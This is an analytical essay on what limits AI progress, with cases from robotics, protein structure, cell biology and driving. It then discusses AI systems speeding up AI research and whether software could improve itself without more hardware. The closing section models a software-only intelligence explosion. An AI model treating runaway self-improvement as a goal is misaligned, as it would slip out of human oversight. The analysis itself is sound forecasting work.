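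Practice in the real world is slow, too. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. A robot that folds a box every 12 seconds would need almost two years to fold as many boxes, even if nobody had to reset anything. More robots can share the work, but they cost money. Pathak calls this a chicken-and-egg problem because robots collect the best data by doing useful work, but they need data before they can do any. Slow trials make robot data expensive, so they are part of the reason for the data shortage rather than an alternative explanation to it. They would matter much less for a learner that needed fewer attempts.

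### Robots in late 2026

General language models have begun to control robots. Eric Jang reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1, the same models that millions of people use for other things, do robotic tasks quite competently. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) found that general-purpose agents were good enough for tasks that depend mostly on planning. In another study, described by The Decoder, models wrote programs to control robots in seven tasks. The models failed without building blocks designed by people, but automatic debugging and repeated attempts made up much of the difference.

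Fast movements are still a problem. When Anthropic tested how well language models could directly control simulated robots, it paused the simulator while the model computed its response. Otherwise, many tests would have failed only because the model reacted too slowly. Faster chips would help with this, which gives the compute view some support.

Forecasts still differ widely. According to Scientific American, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March 2025 that the problem was a few years from being solved, while Brooks predicted ten years or more. Eric Jang expects the first two or three general-purpose home robots to go on sale in October 2027, though they would mostly interest enthusiasts. No result so far refutes Brooks's forecast, which was about profitable humanoids, but the speed of progress since his essay makes ten years look too long.

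So far, the knowledge view has best predicted the course of robotics. Robots lagged while data were scarce and improved quickly once companies had collected hundreds of thousands of hours of data. Supporters of this view were less accurate about which kind of data would help. Much of the useful data came from the web and from people doing tasks with their own hands, and better methods let robots use more of it.

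Proponents of the algorithm view predicted that a good learner would need only a few examples, and robots are starting to learn this way too. GEN-1.5, a later model from Generalist, can learn a new task from as little as 12 seconds of demonstration. But the company attributes this ability to pretraining on large amounts of physical experience, and nobody has yet shown a robot that learns so quickly without such pretraining.

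## Proteins, cells and driving as further tests

In robotics, data and methods improved together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Protein structure prediction is closer to a controlled test, because its best-known program changed completely in two years while the set of protein structures used to train it barely changed.

### Proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred long, that folds into a particular shape. The order of the amino acids largely determines the shape. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years, and researchers deposit the results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank.

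Every two years, a contest called CASP tests prediction programs on proteins whose shapes laboratories have solved but not yet published. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) explains CASP's main score, which is roughly the percentage of amino acids that a program puts in the right place. At 70 the overall shape is right, and at 90 most of the atomic detail is too. The hardest category contains proteins with no detectable relative in the archive of known structures. The best median score in that category was about 40 in 2016. DeepMind's AlphaFold reached 58.9 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached 87 in 2020. Across all categories, the two versions scored 68.5 and 92.4.

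The archive grew by roughly a sixth between the last two contests, but AlphaFold 2 did not train on the new structures. According to Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, its training set included only structures released by 30 April 2018, just before the 2018 contest. Rival teams in 2020 could download the same archive, yet the next best team had a median error of 2.8 ångströms in the position of the chain, compared with 0.96 for AlphaFold 2. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. Compute is also unlikely to explain the gap. Training one model took 128 processor cores about 11 days, or less than 10^22 FLOP, which is under a ten-thousandth of the compute used to train a frontier language model.

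Both versions use evolution to infer which parts of a chain touch. Suppose the amino acids at positions 20 and 85 touch. If a mutation makes one bulkier, the protein may work only if the other becomes smaller, so the two positions tend to change together across species. Lining up the sequences of related proteins therefore gives clues to the shape. The first AlphaFold reduced this alignment to statistics, predicted the distance between each pair of amino acids, and searched for a shape that fitted those distances. But predicted distances can contradict one another. For example, if amino acid A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 5 ångströms from C, A can't be 12 ångströms from C.

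AlphaFold 2's designers built this rule about triangles into the network. It keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids, and updates the entry for A and C using the entry for A and B and the entry for B and C. It also takes in the alignment itself instead of a statistical summary, outputs the positions of the atoms directly, and runs its answer back through itself to refine it.

Jumper and colleagues removed components one at a time and found that many of them contributed to the accuracy. *Starting at Go* interprets these tests to mean that the contributions roughly add up to the whole. Some components could partly replace each other. For example, the network has two ways of updating the table of pairs, and it stayed highly accurate with only one. The leap in accuracy therefore came from many ideas that fit together, as Hanson would expect, but one team combined them in about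 two years, faster than his view would suggest.

In *OpenFold*, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) rebuilt AlphaFold 2 and trained it on random samples of its training set. They used another accuracy score, which runs from 0 to 1. With all of the roughly 132,000 protein chains, the program peaked at 0.83. With 10,000 it passed 0.81, and with only 1,000 it still reached 0.64, slightly above the first AlphaFold's median of 0.62 in the 2018 contest. The first AlphaFold had trained on far more than 1,000, either 29,427 structures according to *A Review of Deep Learning Methods for Antibodies* or more than 100,000 chains according to Ahdritz and colleagues.

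*John Jumper* (2025), a summary of a talk by AlphaFold's lead developer, quotes him as saying that research was "worth 100-fold" of data. That figure is probably too high, because Ahdritz and colleagues tested their program on newly published structures, which are easier on average than contest proteins. The figure also applies only at the first AlphaFold's level of accuracy, and nobody has shown that a hundred times as many structures would have raised the old design's score to 87.

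Even the model trained on 1,000 chains relied on huge collections of sequences for its alignments. One collection that DeepMind used covers 2.2 billion sequences. AlphaFold 2 becomes much less accurate when a protein has fewer than about 30 known relatives, but having more than 100 improves accuracy little. Jumper and colleagues reran the 2020 contest without two of the collections, which include sequences from microbes in the environment. Leaving out either one lowered the average score by less than a point. Leaving out both lowered it by 6.1 points, mainly because the scores for a few proteins fell by more than 20.

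AlphaFold 2 also made some of its own training data. An early version predicted the shapes of about 350,000 proteins, and the final version learned from the confident predictions as well as from real structures. Training on these predictions considerably improved the network's accuracy, though it was accurate without them.

So the algorithm was the bottleneck in 2018, but only because laboratories had spent decades solving structures and sequencing genomes. Someone who invented AlphaFold 2 in 1990 would have had about 500 structures and very few related sequences to align. Memory of particular structures still matters for some proteins that switch between two shapes. *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* concludes that AlphaFold's successes with these proteins come largely from shapes it saw in training.

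More data can also replace some of the specialized design. *SimpleFold* (2025) describes a model with 3 billion parameters that uses only general-purpose Transformer layers, with no table of pairs or triangle rule. It is competitive on standard tests, which seems to support Sutton's Bitter Lesson. But SimpleFold trained on millions of structures that earlier programs had predicted, so it may have learned from those predictions some of the knowledge its designers left out.

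Far fewer structures are known for RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA, than for proteins. Ahdritz and colleagues counted only 1,664 in the archive. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) found in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that programs in the 2024 contest predicted most single proteins about as accurately as experiments can confirm, but that deep learning did no better than older methods on RNA. They think the shortage of RNA structures is the most likely reason. It probably isn't the only one, since training on 1,000 protein chains was enough to match the first AlphaFold. RNA has four building blocks where proteins have 20, so each position in an alignment carries at most 2 bits of information instead of 4.3 and gives weaker clues about which parts of the molecule touch.

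### Cells

Biologists can measure how active each gene is in a single cell by counting the RNA copies the cell has made of it. Several groups have trained large models on such measurements from millions of cells, hoping the models would learn how genes affect one another, much as language models learn grammar from text. A model that had learned this should be able to predict how altering one or two genes changes the activity of a cell's other genes.

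Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five of these models and two other deep-learning programs. In one set of experiments, researchers had boosted 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes in human leukaemia cells. The models could learn from all the single boosts and half of the pairs, and had to predict the other half. The main rival was a simple rule for each gene's activity, measured on a logarithmic scale:

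predicted activity = activity with A boosted + activity with B boosted − normal activity

If a gene's activity is normally 5 and rises to 6 when A is boosted and to 5.5 when B is boosted, the rule predicts 6.5 when both are boosted. The rule uses no data on pairs, yet every model had a substantially larger error.

By design, the rule can't predict interactions, in which two changes together do something that their separate effects don't explain. These made up about 4% of the results. The models could have improved on the rule here, but none of them found interactions better than a second rule that always predicts no change. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also tested predictions for altering single genes that had not been altered in the training data. No deep-learning model consistently did better than predicting the average of the training results.

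The kind of data seems to be a large part of the problem. The best predictor was a simple linear model first trained on data from another experiment in which researchers altered genes. Training first on ordinary cells helped only slightly more than starting from random numbers. If the activity of two genes rises and falls together in ordinary cells, one gene may control the other, or a third may control both. Altering one of the genes can reveal which is true, whereas observing millions more ordinary cells may not.

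The method may also be partly at fault. When Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues gave a linear model what the original models had learned about genes, it predicted as well as or better than the original models did. The original models had therefore learned something useful but used it badly. They had not learned much, though, because the linear model did not consistently predict better with this information than with the training data alone.

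Critics have also questioned the measure. *Systema* compared methods on ten datasets and found that predicting an average effect rivalled established deep-learning programs. It argues for scores that discount the changes many experiments share. Suppose every alteration stresses the cell and moves the same 100 genes by one unit each, plus ten genes of its own by the same amount. Always predicting the average gets the 100 right and misses the ten, for a total squared error of 10. A model that gets the ten right but is off by 0.4 on each of the 100 has an error of 16, so it scores worse even though only it has learned anything specific to the altered gene.

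A better measure may narrow the gap, but it can't easily explain the failure on interactions, where the average effect doesn't help. Later evidence is mixed. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, also found a simple method that beat the best deep-learning models. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* reports better predictions of unseen experiments from a large model trained on pooled experiments on altered cells, which fits the view that earlier models had the wrong kind of data. But in July 2026, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* found no advantage for deep learning on four datasets in the related task of predicting how a new group of cells responds to a known stimulus. A recent review, *Representation learning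 of single-cell RNA-seq data*, notes that the large models do better on some newer measures and describes the matter as undecided. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, all from cancer cells, so their result may not hold for healthy tissue.

### Driving

Data on driving are plentiful. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the robotaxi company Waymo, used 447,000 hours of driving by the company's human safety drivers. That is about 9,000 times the 50 or so hours of practice that many American states require of learner drivers.

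That ratio makes people look better than they are, because learner drivers can already see and can guess what other people will do, and new drivers crash far more often than experienced ones. But the model's task is easier in one respect, because a separate system gives it the locations of lanes, traffic lights and other road users.

The model is a Transformer that predicts movements as a language model predicts words. It uses five seconds of traffic to forecast the next 11 seconds for eight road users, one small movement at a time. Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 versions and found that the loss fell roughly as a power law as compute grew. With ten times the compute, the best model was about 4.3 times larger and trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. For the same amount of compute, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, so it needed much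 more data for its size. The researchers suspect this is partly because most driving is uneventful, so a model has to process a lot of it to learn the less common situations.

Models with a lower loss also drove better. Each model drove in 30-second simulations and failed if it caused a collision or travelled much further or less far than the human driver had. Failures fell as training compute grew, but the curves flattened, perhaps because the recordings were too few, overlapped too much or left out useful detail. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that models that learned by imitation reached a similar plateau after about 20,000 traffic scenes.

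Rare events are harder to learn from because few recordings contain them. The Waymo dataset covers 5.6 million miles. A situation that comes up once in a million miles, such as a mattress sliding off a truck ahead, would appear in it five or six times. American drivers have roughly 1.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so at that rate the dataset would most likely contain none. As with rare facts in text, a model can have an excellent average score and still have learned little about such cases. Baniodeh and colleagues cite research in which adding more unusual situations to the training data brought significant gains. Recordings of other road users can also help. In their own tests, ten miles of these were worth two to three miles of recordings that included Waymo's own car.

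A large taxi service will meet these situations regularly. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, with nearly half of all miles driven without a passenger. If the average ride is five miles, the cars drove about 15 million miles that month, with and without passengers, and would have met the once-in-a-million-miles situation about 15 times, more often than it appears in the whole training set.

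Waymo has nevertheless expanded quickly. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counts 14 cities in September, though The Last Driver License Holder's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026) counts 13 metropolitan areas. In October the company opened to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). It also added nearly 250 square miles of coverage within a week, according to Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026). This is good evidence that driving skills transfer between cities. It is weaker evidence about the learning algorithm alone, because the cars also rely on detailed maps, several kinds of sensor and remote staff who can advise them in confusing situations.

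### Why the cases differ

Protein structure is the most regular of the three. The same geometry and chemistry apply to every protein, and people knew enough of the rules to build some of them into the network. Nobody knows an equivalent of the triangle rule for genes, whose effects can differ from one type of cell to another. Driving is in between, because the physics of cars is simple but other people's behaviour is complicated.

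Some examples also provide more useful information than others. A single protein of 300 amino acids supplies about 45,000 distances between pairs of amino acids, all of which must be consistent with one another. An hour of driving on a straight road may add almost no useful information to a driving model's existing training data. Each experiment on a cell produces thousands of readings, but they show the effects of altering only one or two genes. The 100 genes in the leukaemia experiment form 4,950 possible pairs, and the researchers tested 124 of them. A human cell has about 20,000 genes that code for proteins, and so about 200 million pairs. No laboratory will test them all, so a useful model has to generalize from a tiny fraction.

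Researchers can improve an algorithm faster when its answers are easy to check. Once a laboratory has solved a protein's structure, a computer can quickly score many predictions against it, and CASP gave the field one trusted test. Researchers who study cells still disagree about how to score predictions. Driving models can be checked easily in simulation for ordinary traffic, but not for the rarest failures. Human drivers have 1.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 230 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. If engineers then make a major change to the software, much of that evidence may no longer apply.

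## What each view predicts once AI does AI research

Answers in AI research are unusually quick to check. A developer can try a change to a training recipe on a small model and measure the model's loss within hours. AI systems now do a growing share of this work, and the three views predict different results.

If ideas about learning are the bottleneck, thousands of AI systems doing research day and night should speed up progress greatly, because they can invent methods and write the code to test them much faster than people can. If knowledge of the world is the bottleneck, they should help much less, because they would soon learn what they could from existing data and then have to wait for new recordings, measurements and expert work. If compute is the bottleneck, they would have more ideas than they could test, and progress would have to wait for experiments to finish and for new chips.

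Ryan Greenblatt corrects the knowledge view's prediction by pointing out that AI can also automate data curation. An AI system can write a better filter for web text, invent problems with checkable answers or build a practice environment. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* found that newer text saved more compute than newer recipes did, and that much of the saving came from sorting public web pages better. This kind of progress doesn't have to wait for new data. The prediction still holds for knowledge that nobody has recorded, such as how hard to grip a wet glass or what a new drug does over five years.

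### The losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published

In November 2026 Pachocki published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's code that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The second rate is about seven times the first, though Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

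OpenAI's o3 had a loss of 0.902, which means it gave the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 41%. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, has a loss of 0.761, or about 47%, so it could compress the same code into about 16% fewer bits than o3. An unreleased model that OpenAI had in November reached 0.732.

Kaplan replied in December with Anthropic's own curve. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) lists the curve's values. The article dates Fable 5.2 to September, but according to Epoch AI, Anthropic released it on 9 November.

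| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Early 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 |
| Strongest internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units, so we can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. Anthropic's loss fell by an average of about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview. It then fell at about 0.022 a year from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, released seven months later, and at about 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to the internal model. The acceleration since April therefore appears mainly in models that Anthropic has not released. Some of it may have come earlier, in the 14 months before Mythos Preview. According to Techkoll,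 METR thinks Anthropic's loss fell faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat before.

General capability did not start improving faster when OpenAI's loss did. Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index shows a break in early 2026. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as the reasoning they write before an answer, and that getting better at this can raise test scores while the loss barely changes. The comparison of GPT-4o and o3 fits this explanation. OpenAI may have made most of its progress through reasoning in 2024 and 2025 and more of it through pretraining in 2026, without progressing much faster overall. If so, its loss curve is weaker evidence of accelerating research than it appears.

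### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster

One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a user of the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI was widely known to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw's explanation is that the company fixed its pretraining problems, applied the research it had saved up and then used computing power that had been growing in the meantime. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat and thinks METR should have included it.

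The size of the drop is compatible with this. Between GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by about 0.143, an average of 0.057 a year over two and a half years. That is only about a third of the rate since February 2026. According to the scaling law for language models, ten times the compute removes about a third of the avoidable loss. With no other improvement, getting from o3 to Astra would take about 8 times the compute if half of o3's loss was unavoidable, and about 33 times if two thirds was. Training budgets for notable models have grown about fourfold a year, so two years of missed growth would leave room for a 16-fold increase. This is only a rough check, because the scaling law comes from older models trained on web text, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute it used.

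Better algorithms could also lower the loss without larger training runs, and Anthropic's experience suggests that they do. Faisal reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that outsiders had overestimated their training compute. Kaplan credits algorithmic progress for this. But these models could also have benefited from better text, which people often count as algorithmic progress. Kaplan adds that compute may still be the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it.

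AI help with research is harder to separate from the other explanations because it would work through them. For example, an AI agent might find a better optimizer, clean the training data or fix the faults that had kept a large run from working. The timing is some evidence against AI help as the main cause of the first drop. If Spud really drew on two years of research, people did much of that work before AI agents were very useful. AI help is a more plausible cause of the improvements later in 2026.

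The training data may also have come to resemble the test. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that OpenAI measured the loss on code and that recent models are trained with more emphasis on code. Raschka expects some pretraining gains to come from choices such as how much code to include. A model trained on more code would predict code better without necessarily knowing more about anything else.

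Ivanov found some evidence against this. He measured the losses of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all of it newer than the models' training data. The three sets of losses were strongly correlated, and loss and release date together predicted capability about equally well whichever set he used. But OpenAI's own code is a much narrower test than code in general. If AI systems wrote some of it, newer models might predict it well simply because they had trained on similar output.

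Ord also worried that the shape of the curve was a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample was small. He also mentions a possible problem with tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. GPT-4o's tokenizer has a larger vocabulary than GPT-4's, so it tends to put more text into each token. Suppose a model has a total loss of 100 on a file of 100 tokens. If a new tokenizer splits the file into 90 tokens and the total loss stays the same, the loss per token rises from 1.00 to 1.11, although the model predicts the file equally well. This could hide progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but it can't explain a break in 2026 because the tokenizer changed in 2024.

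Other details of training could matter more. Kaplan warns that a developer could make a model's loss look worse, with little effect on its final abilities, by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining or by adding other training objectives. Developers could also do this by accident. Anthropic's curve is some evidence that the faster fall isn't purely an artefact, because it shows one at another company and on different data, though much less clearly.

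For OpenAI, catching up is the best-supported explanation of the first large drop, with better methods and data probably contributing. It wouldn't explain Anthropic's recent progress as well, because Anthropic's loss had kept falling and most of its models used less compute than outsiders had thought. The companies could publish data that would help to tell these explanations apart:

| Data | What they would help to show |
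|---|---|
| Each model's loss plotted against its training compute | Whether OpenAI improved its training or mostly did more of it |
| Losses on several kinds of new text | Whether the break is specific to code |
| Large models trained with old and new recipes on old and new text | How much came from algorithms and how much from data |
| Monthly records of staff, research compute and AI's share of the work | Whether more AI help came before the gains |
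| Losses through 2027 | Whether the fast fall ends once OpenAI has caught up |

Raschka has asked for the plot with compute on the x-axis. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes publishing how much of its AI research AI performs and how it allocates compute, and gives a snapshot of both. Such figures are most useful when published repeatedly, because a single snapshot can't show which change came first.

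### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, a small METR team also spent 11 weeks looking for acceleration in Anthropic's research. The team reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the earlier period as March 2024 to October 2025 and the interval for the speed-up as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

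The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though it thought other factors had played a larger role in late 2025. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. One would expect this if ideas and the labour of testing them had been limiting progress.

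However, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if one includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, where a delay is least likely according to the knowledge view. Outsiders can't check the most important evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR's team found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which reports the redactions, also states that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

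In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay redrew METR's chart of capability scores and suggested that it shows a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at about 1.6 times the earlier pace. A one-time jump from a bigger model would not show that research had accelerated. dprkay acknowledges that METR argues there was more than a jump, and still expects that using Mythos internally sped up later work.

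Another serious alternative is nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic merely took up large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's progress sped up similarly in 2024, and nobody credited coding agents because they were not good enough then. The suggestion is also consistent with METR's view that factors other than AI help mattered more in late 2025. It explains less well why progress would keep speeding up after that, so the next year of scores should help test it.

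### How much of the credit belongs to research compute

METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but a company also uses compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this research compute accounts for much of the speed-up. The argument uses a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

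Labour here includes work by both people and AI. Suppose AI doubles research labour. With the same compute, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46. But the researchers now have twice as many experiments to run, so the company has good reason to double their compute too. This speeds up progress by a further factor of 2^0.45, or 1.37, for a total factor of 2. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of the speedup and compute for 45%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026) explains how Tadepalli applies this division to METR's 80%, attributing 44% to AI and 36% to research compute, with the other 20% unexplained.

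Some of METR's interviews fit this account. One Anthropic researcher said they could "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked, and another said that code no longer limited them, only ideas and compute. METR expected no serious shortage of compute for experiments over the next year, but Tadepalli replies that this is because Anthropic can buy more compute or reassign what it has.

The calculation is an inference from a formula, not a measurement of what Anthropic did. It assumes that each additional unit of compute costs the same, which Tadepalli concedes is probably false. A company has to buy scarce chips or take them from training and customers. If the cost rises steeply, the company will add less compute, and AI's share of the credit will be larger. With this formula, that share would reach 80% only if the cost of an extra unit rose about 2.5 times with every doubling of compute. Records of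 Anthropic's research compute over time would be much better evidence than any of these assumptions.

The two shares may also measure different things. If Anthropic expanded its research compute because AI had produced more ideas worth testing, AI indirectly caused the part of the acceleration that came from compute. METR's 80% could then be about right as an estimate of AI's total effect, while Tadepalli's 44% better describes what AI would have achieved without extra compute. Tadepalli's division is more useful for predicting what would happen if chips became scarce or a government restricted research compute. Ten times the labour with the same compute would speed up progress by a factor of only about 3.5.

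### Whether software could improve itself without more hardware

Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. In the most extreme version, a software-only intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI software, the improved systems do better research, and progress keeps accelerating although the amount of computing hardware hardly grows.

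Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that in many models the outcome depends on a number called r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run about twice as many AI researchers. But improvements get harder to find, so in a simple model each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of 2^(1/r − 1). Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. If the first doubling takes six months, the next three take about 4.2, 3.0 and 2.1 months when r is 2, and 12, 24 and 48 months when r is 0.5.

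Scale-dependent improvements can make past estimates of r too high. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as training runs got larger, so part of what looks like progress in algorithms came from hardware. During a software-only explosion, compute would stay roughly constant, so the advantage of new algorithms would not grow in this way. Davidson gives an invented example about mixture-of-experts models. If they reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at the scale where researchers discovered them, but by a factor of 4 after training compute had grown a thousandfold, only the 1.1 would be relevant to an explosion with fixed hardware.

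Davidson accepts that this weakens the case for an explosion, but thinks the effect is small because of how companies probably measure progress. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. If the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, the company would naturally estimate that its algorithms improved by a factor of about 3.3 that year. To remove the effect of larger training runs, it should instead use the 2026 algorithms to train a model with only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain is a factor of 2.5.

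Since r depends on growth rates, the correction multiplies it by the ratio of the logarithms of 2.5 and 3.3, which lowers it by about a quarter. An estimate of 1.5 would become about 1.1, still enough for an explosion, but an estimate of 1.2 would become about 0.9, which is too low. So even a modest correction could change the answer if r is close to 1. These numbers are invented too, and are only meant to show how the calculation works.

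The bias is much larger when researchers compare new models with very old ones. If an algorithm's advantage grows with compute as fast as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM did in small experiments, a thousandfold increase in compute makes that advantage look about seven times larger. A year of threefold growth in compute makes it look only about 1.4 times larger, and four months at the same rate only about 1.1 times. A company that compares each new recipe with its recent predecessor therefore gets an estimate fairly close to the one that matters, while historical studies that compare today's models with those of 2012 do not.

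Davidson is guessing about what companies do and asks them to publish the data needed to check. The most useful figures would come from retraining models with new recipes and the previous year's amount of compute, which a large company could easily afford. These figures still wouldn't show how much of a gain came from better text, or whether the company could have found the new recipe without a growing supply of compute for experiments.
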